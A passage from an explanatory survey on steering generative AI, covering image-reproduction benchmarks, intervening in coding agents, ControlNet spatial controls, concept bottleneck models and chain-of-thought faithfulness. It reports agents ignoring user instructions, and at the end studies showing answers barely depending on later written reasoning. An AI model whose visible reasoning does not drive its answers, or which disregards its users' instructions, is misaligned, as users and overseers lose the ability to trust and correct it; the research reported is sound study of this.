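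But the users could not use any word from the target headline unless the original also contained it. This rule stopped them from pasting in the answer, but it also made the task less realistic, since someone who wanted "Progeny" in a headline would type that word.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a different control called *image steering*. The user writes one prompt, and the model shows two variations on the resulting image. The user picks one or keeps the current image, and the model then varies that image. They used reinforcement learning to set how much the suggestions should differ from the current image in each round. The training used 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program always picked the suggestion closest to the target.

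In a study with 500 people, this more than doubled the improvement between first and last image compared with rewriting prompts. The average gain in similarity was 0.053 against 0.025 on the same kind of images as before, and 0.072 against 0.029 on abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. Random suggestions fell in between. These gains are small, given that reproductions in the main benchmark averaged about 0.65 on the same scale. DreamSim was the score in both training and the final comparison, so human raters might have found a smaller difference. The experiment used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and fairly small model.

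The result is still striking because the users could express so little. Choosing among three images conveys at most 1.6 bits, so four rounds convey about six, far less than a rewritten paragraph. A control that conveys little information can work better than one that conveys a lot, provided the model reliably acts on that information.

### Evidence from 2026

No one seems to have repeated the reproduction benchmark on the image models of 2026, which may well follow prompts better. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of tools for designing textures, participants praised Google's Nano Banana for giving them fine control over which texture went on which part of an image, as long as they could say what they wanted. These few comments don't measure steerability, but they suggest that the 60% figure is out of date.

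For language models, the best newer evidence comes from Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite texts and scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each from 0 to 1. The source text, the goal and the result are then three points in the same space, and the *steering error* is the distance from the result to the goal. They call the part of the error along the direction the user asked for *miscalibration*, which means the model moved too far or not far enough. They call the part at right angles to that direction *side effects*, which means the model changed things the user hadn't mentioned.

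Llama 3.3 70B made texts more formal when the prompt only asked for them to be harder to read. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger models were better calibrated but had nearly as many such side effects, and rewording the prompt didn't eliminate them.

The models were usually capable of good rewrites. When the researchers took the best of four attempts from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it beat every single-try result, including GPT-4.1's. In the terms of Vafa and colleagues, much of the loss was a steerability gap. Fine-tuning the small model on a simpler version of the task, with only difficulty and formality, cut its average error from 0.300 to 0.119, though side effects remained. Before that training, it had returned the source text unchanged for 13% of prompts. Such copying has no side effects but is useless, like a model that has no steerability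 gap because it can produce only one output.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, take their definitions from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. A result is *reachable* from a given starting point if some sequence of prompts leads to it, and a model is *controllable* over a set of results if every result in the set is reachable from every starting point. They ignore results whose probability is below a threshold $p$, which excludes images that turn up only once in several hundred tries. They also prove how many samples a tester needs. If formality is divided into ten bands, for example, 104 samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every band that comes up at least 5% of the time.

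Three small language models had up to five turns to write a story at a requested level of formality. None could reach every level from an instruction alone. Two could when the first prompt included five examples, but they often overshot, even though the feedback stated the requested and produced levels. The image model that counted best was off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20. The guarantees hold only for the prompts, starting points and scoring method that the tester chose. They also cover only whether a working prompt exists, and a person might never find it.

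### Steering an agent partway through a task

None of these measures fits a coding agent well, because it takes many steps before it delivers anything and the user may want to intervene partway through. In one exchange recorded in *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

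Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define steerability by what happens after an intervention like that. They divide an agent's run into segments, each with a *control point*, such as a choice between two approaches or a request for confirmation. The user intervenes at a control point and the agent continues, which gives a changed run $\tau'$. An evaluator compares this with a reference run $\tau^*$ that contains the change the user intended. Steerability is the average similarity over control points and interventions:

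$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}(\tau', \tau^*)\right]$$

Suppose a theatre manager has an agent building a booking page. The agent has finished the seating plan and proposes a new database, but she tells it to use her existing spreadsheet of seats. In the reference run, the agent switches to the spreadsheet and leaves the seating plan alone. An agent scores badly if it ignores her instruction, and it also loses marks if it follows the instruction but rebuilds the seating plan.

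Unlike the reproduction benchmark, this measure mixes steerability with ability. If the agent can't work with spreadsheets, its score falls even when the manager's instruction was clear. Taking the reference from one of the agent's own successful runs would help separate the two, for the same reason that sampling the target image does.

The score also covers only the control points that the agent offers. An agent that asks only about the colour of a button, and uses the colour the user picks, could get full marks while choosing everything else itself. To catch this, Wang and colleagues propose a second measure, *structural steerability*, which compares the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration. They offer both measures as targets for future experiments, and leave open how to score similarity when many different runs would be equally good.

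*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) recommends running the task many times with and without the intervention and comparing how often the agent succeeds, which requires no reference run. Repetition is necessary because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. But this comparison only shows whether the intervention helped to solve the task, and an agent could solve it while ignoring the user's instructions about how to do so. That is a real possibility, since the same study traced nearly all the failures it examined under its own system to agents that didn't properly follow correct advice. That advice came from a program, so agents might respond differently to instructions from people.

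Users also need a way to intervene at the right place. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found the existing ways of correcting the agents too coarse. Letting a run continue risked spreading the error, and restarting threw away good work. Yan and colleagues built a tool that lets the user branch off from an earlier step. Such a tool would raise the formula's score only if the extra branching points counted as control points.

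### Unformed goals and other people

The reproduction benchmark gives the user a goal, and the coding measure assumes that a reference run exists. Many people start with neither. *PolyGandr* (2026) points out that users may recognise a variation they like without knowing how to ask for it, and one participant in *OnomaCompass* complained that prompting "can only express what is already in my head." If the manager sees an accidental blue version of her poster and prefers it, her reward function has changed. Her steering was bad under the old function but good under the new one, and the equation doesn't specify which to use.

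Some tools help people form a goal. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that asks the user visual questions, and attributes part of the system's better ratings to users working out what they wanted. A steerability score would miss that benefit because it takes the goal as given. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on tasks where the user revises the goal partway through, which are hard even for strong models. This comes closer to measuring the benefit, but the benchmark still supplies the new goal.

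Both measures also leave out effects on anyone but the user. If the manager wants a poster that falsely advertises "last few seats" and gets exactly that, her steerability gap is zero, even if people hurry to buy tickets because of it. The framework also counts some safeguards as defects. A model that can't produce convincing forged tickets has a larger producibility gap for a forger, and one that can produce them but doesn't when he prompts it has a larger steerability gap.

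## Steering images with sketches, poses and masks

Participants in the reproduction benchmark could only type, and a sentence is a poor way to specify a picture. "An actress bowing at the left of the stage" leaves open how far left she stands, how deep the bow is, where her hands are and how much of the frame she fills. The theatre manager could describe each of these, but instructions like "right arm out at forty degrees" are tedious to write, and image models often get them wrong. *SpatialFusion* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-4o level off at roughly 60% accuracy when a prompt specifies which way the camera or an object should point, and that nearly all models fail at stated quantities.

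*Spatial conditioning* means guiding an image model with a map of where things should be. The map can be an edge drawing, a stick figure showing a pose, a depth map whose brightness shows distance, or a segmentation map whose coloured regions show kinds of object. It can also be a mask, which marks the part of the picture to change. A stick figure with 17 joints placed on a 512 by 512 grid carries up to 306 bits of information about the body's position. But models trained on captions alone had not learned to use such a map.

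### From noise to picture

Most of these models are *diffusion models*. During training, software adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and, over perhaps 20 to 50 steps, repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it. The main structure appears in the early steps, as *Heeding the Inner Voice* (2025) notes, so a control that acts only near the end cannot move a figure across the frame. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, in which 64 by 64 cells represent 512 by 512 pixels, and decodes the result at the end.

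### How ControlNet adds a map

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, taught Stable Diffusion to follow maps with a method called ControlNet. The obvious approach would have been to keep training the model on pictures paired with maps. But the largest datasets of that kind had about 100,000 images, some 50,000 times fewer than the collection behind Stable Diffusion, and a large model trained further on so little data tends to forget what it knew. ControlNet avoids this as follows:

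1. Freeze all the original weights.
2. Copy the encoder, the half of the network that turns the noisy picture into internal features, and leave the copy trainable.
3. Shrink the map to 64 by 64 cells with a small extra network and feed it to the copy.
4. Connect the copy to the original through *zero convolutions*, simple layers whose weights and biases all start at zero.
5. Train the new parts to predict noise as usual, but blank out half of the captions so that the network has to work out the content from the map.

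Take one block of the network, $F$, with frozen weights $\Theta$. It normally turns its input $x$ into $y = F(x;\Theta)$. With a map $c$, a trainable copy with weights $\Theta_c$, and two zero convolutions $Z$, the output becomes

$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z\big(F(x + Z(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\big)$$

When training starts, $Z$ outputs zero for any input, so the second term disappears and $y_c = y$. The model makes exactly the pictures it made before, so training begins with a working model rather than one that random new layers have disrupted.

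A layer can learn even if its weights and biases all start at zero. In the simplest case, the layer has a single weight $w$ and outputs $wv + b$, where $v$ is the incoming feature. When $w = b = 0$, the output is zero, but its rate of change with respect to $w$ is $v$, which generally isn't zero. The first training step can therefore change the weights of the outer zero convolution, and after that the copy and the inner zero convolution start learning too.

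When Zhang and colleagues started these layers with random weights instead of zeros, ControlNet did about as badly as a stripped-down version with no copy of the encoder. They also found that the model abruptly begins to follow maps after thousands of training steps, usually before step 10,000.

ControlNet also took little computing power to train. Zhang and colleagues trained a depth version in five days on one consumer graphics card. When 12 users tried to tell its pictures from those of a model trained on a large cluster, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

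### A bow at the left of the frame

Suppose the manager wants the bowing actress on her poster. She finds a photo of someone bowing and runs a pose detector on it, which produces a stick figure on a black background. She drags the figure to the left third of the canvas and types "an actress in a green coat on an empty stage". At each denoising step, the frozen model works on the noisy picture and the prompt, while the copy works on those and the stick figure and adds its features to the frozen model's. The two sources of guidance leave a good deal open:

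- *The pose map sets*, at least roughly, where the actress stands, how large she is, how far she bends and where her limbs are.
- *The prompt sets* the green coat and the empty stage.
- *The model chooses* her face, age and expression, the cut of the coat, the lighting, and what the other two thirds of the picture look like.

The model's choices also affect what the picture means. The same bow can look like a curtain call or an apology, depending on the face and the light. If the manager's prompt is vague and the map is ambiguous, the model even determines what the shapes represent.

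The map also doesn't reliably control everything it appears to set. In one example from *CPO* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025), ControlNet received the pose of one person and drew several people.

### Soft and hard control

A learned pose condition is a *soft control*, meaning that it makes the wanted result more likely but doesn't guarantee it at any strength. Most ControlNet software lets users adjust the strength. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a setting of zero as unconstrained generation and higher settings as an increasing bias towards the map. It also notes that ControlNet learns only from pictures paired with maps, so it may handle a contortionist badly if its training pairs contained none.

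A *hard control* makes results outside the stated limits impossible by construction. When the manager masks part of a photo, the software can let the model paint whatever it likes and then paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask. If $M$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, $g$ is the generated picture and $o$ the original, the result is

$$M \cdot g + (1 - M) \cdot o$$

Outside the mask this equals $o$, no matter how badly the model behaves. The guarantee comes from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. (Constrained decoding, which stops a language model from producing text outside a set grammar, is hard in the same sense.)

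The guarantee holds only if the software pastes the final pixels. If it blends the compressed versions instead, decoding can alter the protected area, and if it softens the edge of the mask, a narrow band changes. Software can also give the mask to the model as another input. *Appearance Pointers* (Sajnani, 2026) uses masks this way to guide a model towards the right material or object in each region. This soft control is useful, but users may not be able to tell it from a hard one on the screen.

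Hard control has a drawback even when it works perfectly. If the manager masks only the spot where the red chair should go, the model can't paint the chair's shadow on the floor outside the mask. She has to predict which other parts of the image the chair will affect and mask those too.

### Measuring whether the picture matches the map

Researchers usually test soft controls by *re-extraction*. They give the model a map, run a detector on the finished picture to get a second map, and compare the two. *Noise Consistency Training* (2025) defines adherence as the distance between the two maps. For segmentation, the usual score is *intersection over union*, the area where two regions overlap divided by the area they cover together. ControlNet scored 0.35 in the original tests by Zhang and colleagues. Real photos scored only 0.58 because the detector makes mistakes, so 0.58 is a more sensible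 ceiling than 1.

Later methods build this check into training. *ControlNet++* (2024) penalises the model for differences between the two maps. CPO shows the model a picture with its correct map and with a slightly wrong map, which a detector has extracted from a generated picture, and trains the model to prefer the correct one. Lyu and colleagues compared all three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

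| Map | ControlNet | ControlNet++ | CPO | Real photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation (overlap, %) | 32.55 | 43.64 | 44.81 | 55.07 |
| Pose (detection precision, %) | 72.53 | – | 87.98 | 92.54 |
| Edges (match, %) | 34.65 | 38.03 | 39.28 | 100 |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 35.90 | 28.32 | 27.49 | 0 |

For edges and depth, the same detector made the maps and scores the pictures, so real photos automatically get perfect scores. For poses, CPO closed 77% of the gap between ControlNet and real photos.

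That figure may be somewhat too high, since the same pose detector supplied the wrong maps in training and the scores in the test. A model could score higher by learning the detector's quirks. Lyu and colleagues also asked 15 people which picture best matched a depth map. The participants chose CPO's picture 47% of the time, ControlNet++'s 40%, and a third system's the rest of the time. People therefore saw an improvement too, but nobody ran this check on poses, where the measured gain was largest.

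A low average error can hide large errors on small objects. In *PixelControl*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 2,000 pictures and found that they mostly got the overall layout right but let boundaries drift and sometimes dropped small objects. ControlNet's average depth error was 45% of the true depth over whole pictures, but 149% on objects that filled less than a tenth of the frame. Compression is one likely reason, since each cell in Stable Diffusion's compressed picture represents 64 pixels. The PixelControl method works directly on the pixels and strengthens the control near boundaries. Its average error was 14% on both measures, though it too trains on a version of the test.

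### Adherence and image quality

Making a model follow a sketch more closely can make the picture worse. Zhang and colleagues had 12 people rank pictures made from 20 sketches, with 5 as the best rank. Doubling the guidance strength of an older method, Sketch-Guided Diffusion, raised its rank for matching the sketch from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its rank for quality from 3.21 to 2.52. ControlNet ranked above both settings on both measures, with 4.28 for matching the sketch and 4.22 for quality. A better method can therefore improve both, though users of a particular method may still have to trade one for the other.

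The standard automatic measure of quality is *FID*, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones (lower is better). Stable Diffusion scored 6.09 without a map and 15.27 with ControlNet and segmentation maps. Scores for aesthetics and for matching the text hardly changed, so the loss of quality may be less visible than one would expect from the FID.

Lyu and colleagues found similar trade-offs within their own method. Removing the part of training that preserves the original model raised segmentation overlap from 44.81 to 46.01 but worsened FID from 30.30 to 31.37. Lowering the general guidance setting from 7.5 to 3 improved both overlap and FID, but the pictures matched their captions slightly less well. A developer can make almost any setting look best by reporting only one of these scores. Lyu and colleagues leave open how to compare methods fairly when all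 three scores change together.

### When the map and the words disagree

The manager may not find a map that fits her idea. If she wants a cat playing the guitar, she will probably have to use the pose of a human guitarist. In *SemanticControl*, Joung, Chae and Kim (2025) tested this problem with 201 mismatched pairs of maps and prompts, such as a person's pose with a prompt about a dog. ControlNet tends to follow the map over the prompt, which can produce a toy dog's head on a human body.

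Turning down the map's strength helps. With depth maps, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.4 raised the average score on ImageReward, which is trained to predict which pictures people prefer, from −0.31 to 0.57. But a single setting weakens the map everywhere, including around the guitar, where it was useful. SemanticControl first runs the model with a prompt that does fit the map, such as "a man playing the guitar", and records which regions respond to "playing" and "guitar". It then keeps the map strong in those regions, weakens it elsewhere, and gives the word "cat" more influence. This raised the average score to 1.15.

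Whether that is better steering depends on what the user wants. Joung and colleagues assume that the words should take priority wherever the two conflict. A choreographer who wants an exact pose and doesn't mind which animal holds it would want the pose to take priority. The strength dial is crude, but it lets the user decide which matters more.

Maps can also conflict. *AtteConDA* (2026) shows that depth and edge maps given together can distort a picture, especially in complicated street scenes, because the two kinds of guidance can cancel out where they overlap. PixelControl handles such pairs better than competing methods but still follows each map less closely than when that map is given alone. Its depth error rises from 14% to 18% when an edge map is added. Adding a new control may therefore weaken the ones a user set earlier.

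### Newer models and editing by instruction

Many newer image models are transformers, which treat a picture as a sequence of small patches. ControlNet's parallel network still works with them. *GazeDiT* (2026) tests it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 alongside a simpler method, OminiControl, which encodes the map as patches and appends them to the sequence. *ReaDiT Guidance* (2026) extends depth, pose and edge control to video, and adds control over the camera's path and the movement in the scene.

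SpatialFusion instead handles three-dimensional layout by generating a depth map internally and using it to guide the picture, which raises accuracy on camera and object direction above 70%. The user only has to write a sentence, but the depth map would be a much better control if she could also see and correct it.

General editing models have improved at following written instructions such as "move the chair to the left". *JoyAI-Image* (2026) follows instructions to move objects and the camera more accurately than the video models it was compared with. If written instructions work well enough, people may stop using maps.

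*Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave ordinary editing models segmentation and depth maps as ordinary input images and instructed them to turn the maps into photos, without ControlNet or extra training. With segmentation maps, Qwen-Image-Edit reached an overlap of 46.24, above ControlNet++'s 43.64. With depth maps, its error was 33.83, better than the original ControlNet's but worse than ControlNet++'s 28.32.

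The segmentation result slightly overstates the editor's ability, because Yang and colleagues wrote richer captions for it and found that richer captions improve adherence. Even so, a general model can clearly do much of what used to need a special network, which makes ControlNet less necessary, at least for coarse layouts. Maps are still needed, since the users in this experiment supplied them.

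Extra training still helps with poses. In *Canvas-to-Image*, Dalva, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-Image-Edit on canvases where the user pastes cut-outs of people, draws labelled boxes and overlays stick figures. For scenes with four posed people, adherence rose from 4.03 to 4.47 on a 1-to-5 scale, while Google's Nano Banana scored 3.44. A language model gave these scores, so small differences mean little. Faces resembled the cut-outs much less in the test with stick figures (0.300 on a similarity score) than in the one without (0.592). This may be another case of one control weakening another.

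In commercial software, written instructions so far seem to be joining spatial controls rather than replacing them. In August 2026 Adobe added Markup to Photoshop, a feature that lets users draw on a picture to show where and how generated content should appear, according to gen-ai.news' *Photoshop's new 'Markup' feature lets you draw on images* (2026). The same day, John (2026), in *Adobe seems to be fully embracing AI prompt-based editing in Photoshop*, described the software as leaning further into prompts. In November, Adobe (2026) announced an agent for its Firefly software that users direct in their own words, alongside new tools for precise editing.

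### Do people get closer to what they want?

Re-extraction measures how well a model follows a map, but not whether a person can make a good one. In *SketchFlex*, Lin, Xia and Ye (2025) compared three tools by asking 12 people, mostly novices, to recreate two reference pictures. One took only text. Another let them roughly sketch regions and describe each one. The third, SketchFlex, also suggested descriptions and turned the rough sketches into cleaner outlines that users could choose from and move around.

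The objects' overlap with the reference was 0.314 with text, 0.418 with region sketches and 0.535 with SketchFlex. Participants rated how well the results matched their intentions at an average of 3.16, 4.08 and 6.16 out of 7, respectively.

These differences are large, but everyone used the tools in the same order, with SketchFlex last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Measuring overlap also favors sketches, because it tests what they express best. On the harder picture, the gap between region sketches and SketchFlex was small enough to be due to chance. The study is still decent evidence that spatial controls help people who already know where things should go.

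The quality of the map depends on the user's skill. In interviews before the study, one experienced designer described building a 3D model to get a depth map. A novice painter searched the web for photos of roughly the right pose and usually settled for one that didn't quite fit. *Depth-to-Image Synthesis-Driven Generative Unguided Depth Completion* (2026) notes that ControlNet works well with complete depth maps but often produces poor geometry from sparse ones.

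SketchFlex makes up for users' lack of skill by having AI do part of the steering. Participants generally liked this, though one complained about rewriting unwanted suggestions one at a time. It remains an instrument as long as users check the suggested outlines and reject the wrong ones, but if they accept whatever appears, the system is choosing the composition.

### A correct layout can still mislead

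Suppose the manager photographs her theatre on a quiet night, masks the empty seats and gives the model a map of seated people. The model follows every pose, and the software restores every pixel outside the mask. The picture would get a perfect score on re-extraction, and the hard control would have worked exactly as intended, but the poster would falsely show a full house.

Both controls have worked. The soft control brings the picture close to the map, and the hard control protects the pixels the manager didn't select, but neither affects whether the picture suits its purpose. If the bowing actress looks miserable on a poster for a comedy, the manager can see that and try again. People who buy tickets because the picture shows a full house, however, can't see what the seats looked like before the edit.

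## Editing a model's concepts and written reasoning

SpatialFusion's internal depth map is an *intermediate representation*, something a system produces between request and result. Lists of concepts, chains of reasoning, programs and plans are others, and they are often easier to correct than the finished result. But a system can display something editable without the edits doing what the user expects. Editing gives real control under three conditions:

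1. *Dependence.* The output depends on the representation alone.
2. *Completeness.* The representation contains every consequential choice.
3. *Shared meaning.* The user reads the representation as the model does.

Suppose a generator writes a design brief for the theatre manager before making a poster, and she changes "solemn" to "festive". If the generator ignores the brief and works from her original request, the poster will still be solemn. If the brief doesn't cover the poster's wording, editing the brief won't keep out the phrase "last few seats". And if the "festive" posters in the training data mostly showed Christmas trees, her poster may include one too.

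### Concept bottleneck models

One family of models meets the dependence condition by design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the older idea of making a model predict a set of concepts that people have chosen, and then predict the answer from those concepts and nothing else. Their main example was grading arthritis from X-rays of knees. If $x$ is the X-ray, $\hat{c}$ the list of predicted concept values and $\hat{y}$ the predicted grade, the two stages are

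$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The real model used ten concepts that radiologists themselves use, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A toy version with two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3, shows how a correction works. Let the second stage be

$$\hat{y} = 0.4 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.9 \times \text{spurs}$$

The first stage gives an X-ray a narrowing value of 1 and a spur value of 2, so the second stage computes 2.2, which rounds to grade 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The second stage now computes 0.4, which rounds to 0, so her correction changes the diagnosis from grade 2 to grade 0.

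Editing the concepts has no effect on the grade in a *multi-task* network, which predicts both in parallel from the same image. Such a network can display the same list of concepts, so a user could tell the two designs apart only by making an edit.

The bottleneck model graded knees as accurately as an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 grades for the bottleneck model, depending on how they trained it, and 0.44 for the ordinary network. Replacing two of the ten concept values with the true ones cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They also tested photos of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting concepts helped with the birds too, but it took several corrections to make a large difference.

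The corrections in these tests came from the datasets' labels, with no radiologist or birdwatcher taking part. For the birds, the researchers gave every member of a species the same attributes, which made the corrections more consistent than real ones. The results therefore show how much accurate corrections can help, but not how often people would make them.

The training method also affects how well a model responds to corrections. If developers train the second stage on true concept values, it learns to use those values as they are. If they train both stages together, the first stage can adapt the values to suit the second. On the birds, joint training lowered the error from 24.0% to 19.9% before any corrections, but the jointly trained model then benefited less from them. One jointly trained knee model, trained with little weight on concept accuracy, did slightly worse after correction.

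### How accurate corrections can make an answer worse

The usual explanation is *concept leakage*, meaning that a concept's value carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose hardened bone is also a sign of severe arthritis, but the toy model has no concept for it. Joint training rewards accurate grades, so the first stage may learn to raise the spur value whenever the bone looks hard. A patient with one small spur and hardened bone then gets a spur value of 2 instead of 1. The model outputs 2.2, which rounds to the correct grade of 2. When the radiologist sees the small spur and changes the value to 1, the output falls to 1.3, which rounds to grade 1. Her correction was accurate, but it also removed the information about hardened bone, which she had no way of knowing the spur value contained.

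The model in this example still meets the dependence condition, since the grade comes entirely from the two values. But the list was incomplete, so training encoded the missing information in the "spurs" value, which no longer matched what the radiologist meant by "spurs".

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The objective rewards a value for containing everything about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so in principle a single value could encode the entire image. In one test, models had to name an object's shape using concepts that covered its other properties. The standard concept bottleneck got 99.9% of the shapes right, while two models that kept more strictly to the concepts got about 24%. Nearly all of the standard model's success therefore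 came from information outside its concept list.

Suspiciously high accuracy can therefore be a sign of leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts. Another measure compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies that measure to four designs and finds a score of 0.0017 for an energy-based model, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. But the energy-based model's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of the concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that editing the concepts will change the answer.

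### What it costs to remove leakage

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty for any information in a value that its concept can't account for. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the value towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent, which leaves less room for hidden information. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9% on the shape task and from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds. A weak penalty didn't reduce accuracy on birds, but it removed little of the leakage. They don't regard the lost accuracy as a defect, because the model had gained that accuracy only by using information outside the concepts.

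Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues the opposite:

1. Real lists of concepts nearly always leave out something the task requires.
2. A model that can use only the list will therefore be inaccurate.
3. People rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability.
4. So designers should let the missing information through, but keep it separate from the values that users edit.

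Espinosa Zarlenga tested bird-identification models with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, which also had 500 unlabelled values that could carry any information, identified 73.3%. Without special training, users' corrections do little for a model like this, because it can rely on the unlabelled values instead. The second model's training therefore also penalised wrong answers after software had replaced all the concept values with the true ones. After this training, corrections improved the model's accuracy.

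It also used the concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, an average of 4.31 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also among the strict model's top five, about the same overlap as between two strict models. This is good evidence that the labelled values had kept their meaning. But the model still fails the completeness condition, because its choice between two similar species might depend on the 500 unlabelled values, which the user can neither read nor change. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model can't explain the missing information either. That is true, but the user can at least trace a strict model's mistakes to the concepts on the list.

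A further problem is that users correct a few concepts and leave the rest. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on a bird dataset, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with the special training, 91.2% of the orders at some point made the model's predictions worse on average than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each individual correction that made predictions worse reduced this to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

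The harm was usually slight, and the new penalty reduced the average worst case by another 93%. But Verghese and colleagues prove that accurate corrections can in principle do unlimited damage, even when a model almost perfectly meets Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions: the missing information gets through, and it stays out of the editable values. They think this happens because the second stage adapts to the combinations of values the first stage usually produces, including its usual mistakes. If a birdwatcher marks a wing as white but leaves "grey wing" switched on, the second stage gets a combination that may never have occurred in training.

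### Concepts inside generative models

The completeness condition is much harder to meet for a generator, because no list of concepts describes a whole picture or essay. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) considers two designs for molecules that researchers first tried on images. Both start from the *latent vector*, the list of numbers that the generator turns into an output. One design inserts a layer of concepts between that vector and the output. The other leaves a finished generator unchanged and trains a small separate module to read concepts off the vector. When a user changes a concept, software searches for a new vector that gives the desired reading, and the generator turns it into an output similar to the original.

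*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that searching for a vector steered images better than editing an inserted layer. But a search that targets only the model's readout of its concepts can fail to produce the requested output. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) built a restaurant-review generator with settings for sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. Software adjusted the generator's internal representation until the model's own readout showed all four requested values. The text matched the requested values only 41% to 47% of the time, compared with about 42.5% for random guessing. A language model rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review.

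The search had found codes that satisfied the readout but lay three to seven times further from the training codes than a code that worked. The readout and the generator both used the code, but they used it differently, so a user of this original version would have seen four correct settings next to a bad review. Bing and Shao got much better results by estimating the average code of reviews with the requested attributes. That raised the match to between 55% and 76%, depending on the model, even for a combination of attributes missing from the training data.

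The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model predicts a token, it splits its internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

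Here $\hat{k}$ is the contribution of the labelled concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the contribution of a larger set of unlabelled concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of these three contributions, so a user can see how much the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" contributed to producing a particular word.

Madsen and colleagues also state formal requirements that resemble the three conditions above. The concepts must be part of the computation, they must account for at least a specified share of the prediction, and their labels must describe them accurately. But the equation alone doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on the labelled concepts. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were meaningless. Training has to make the concepts matter, for example by randomly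 removing part of the remainder so that the model can't rely on it.

Editing a concept can have strange effects even when the concept is well labelled. When Madsen and colleagues simply subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their directions inside the model were opposite to the concept's. The final version of the method therefore lowers only the scores of words that the concept favours.

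### Does the answer follow the written reasoning?

Reasoning models write out their working, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A user could read it, correct a wrong assumption and let the model continue from there. This control is attractive because the text is in ordinary language and nobody has to list concepts beforehand. But the model still has access to the original question and can do a lot of computation that it never writes down, so written reasoning doesn't strictly meet the dependence condition. Researchers have to test how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

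Lanham and colleagues established the basic method in 2023. They cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after someone has wrecked the reasoning, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. Later experiments vary the design:

- *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes problems that the model got right, corrupts one step and deletes everything after it, so that later correct steps can't repair the damage.
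- *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has a second language model, with instructions to act as "an evil mathematician", write a plausible but wrong next step in the same style. In another version, the second model rewords the reasoning and keeps every piece of information.

How much a model's answer depends on a reasoning step seems to vary with the step's position. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the boundary in the reasoning after which the model, if made to stop, would already give its final answer. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They corrupted numbers in its reasoning and then made it answer at once. With 20% corruption, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the corruption came before the boundary and in 95% when it came after. With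 50% corruption before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in only 27% of runs.

The early reasoning affected the answer, but the later reasoning hardly did, even in the frequent passages where the model appeared to question or recheck its answer. A user who corrected a mistake in one of those passages would probably not change the answer. The user also can't tell from reading the text where the reasoning stops having much effect.

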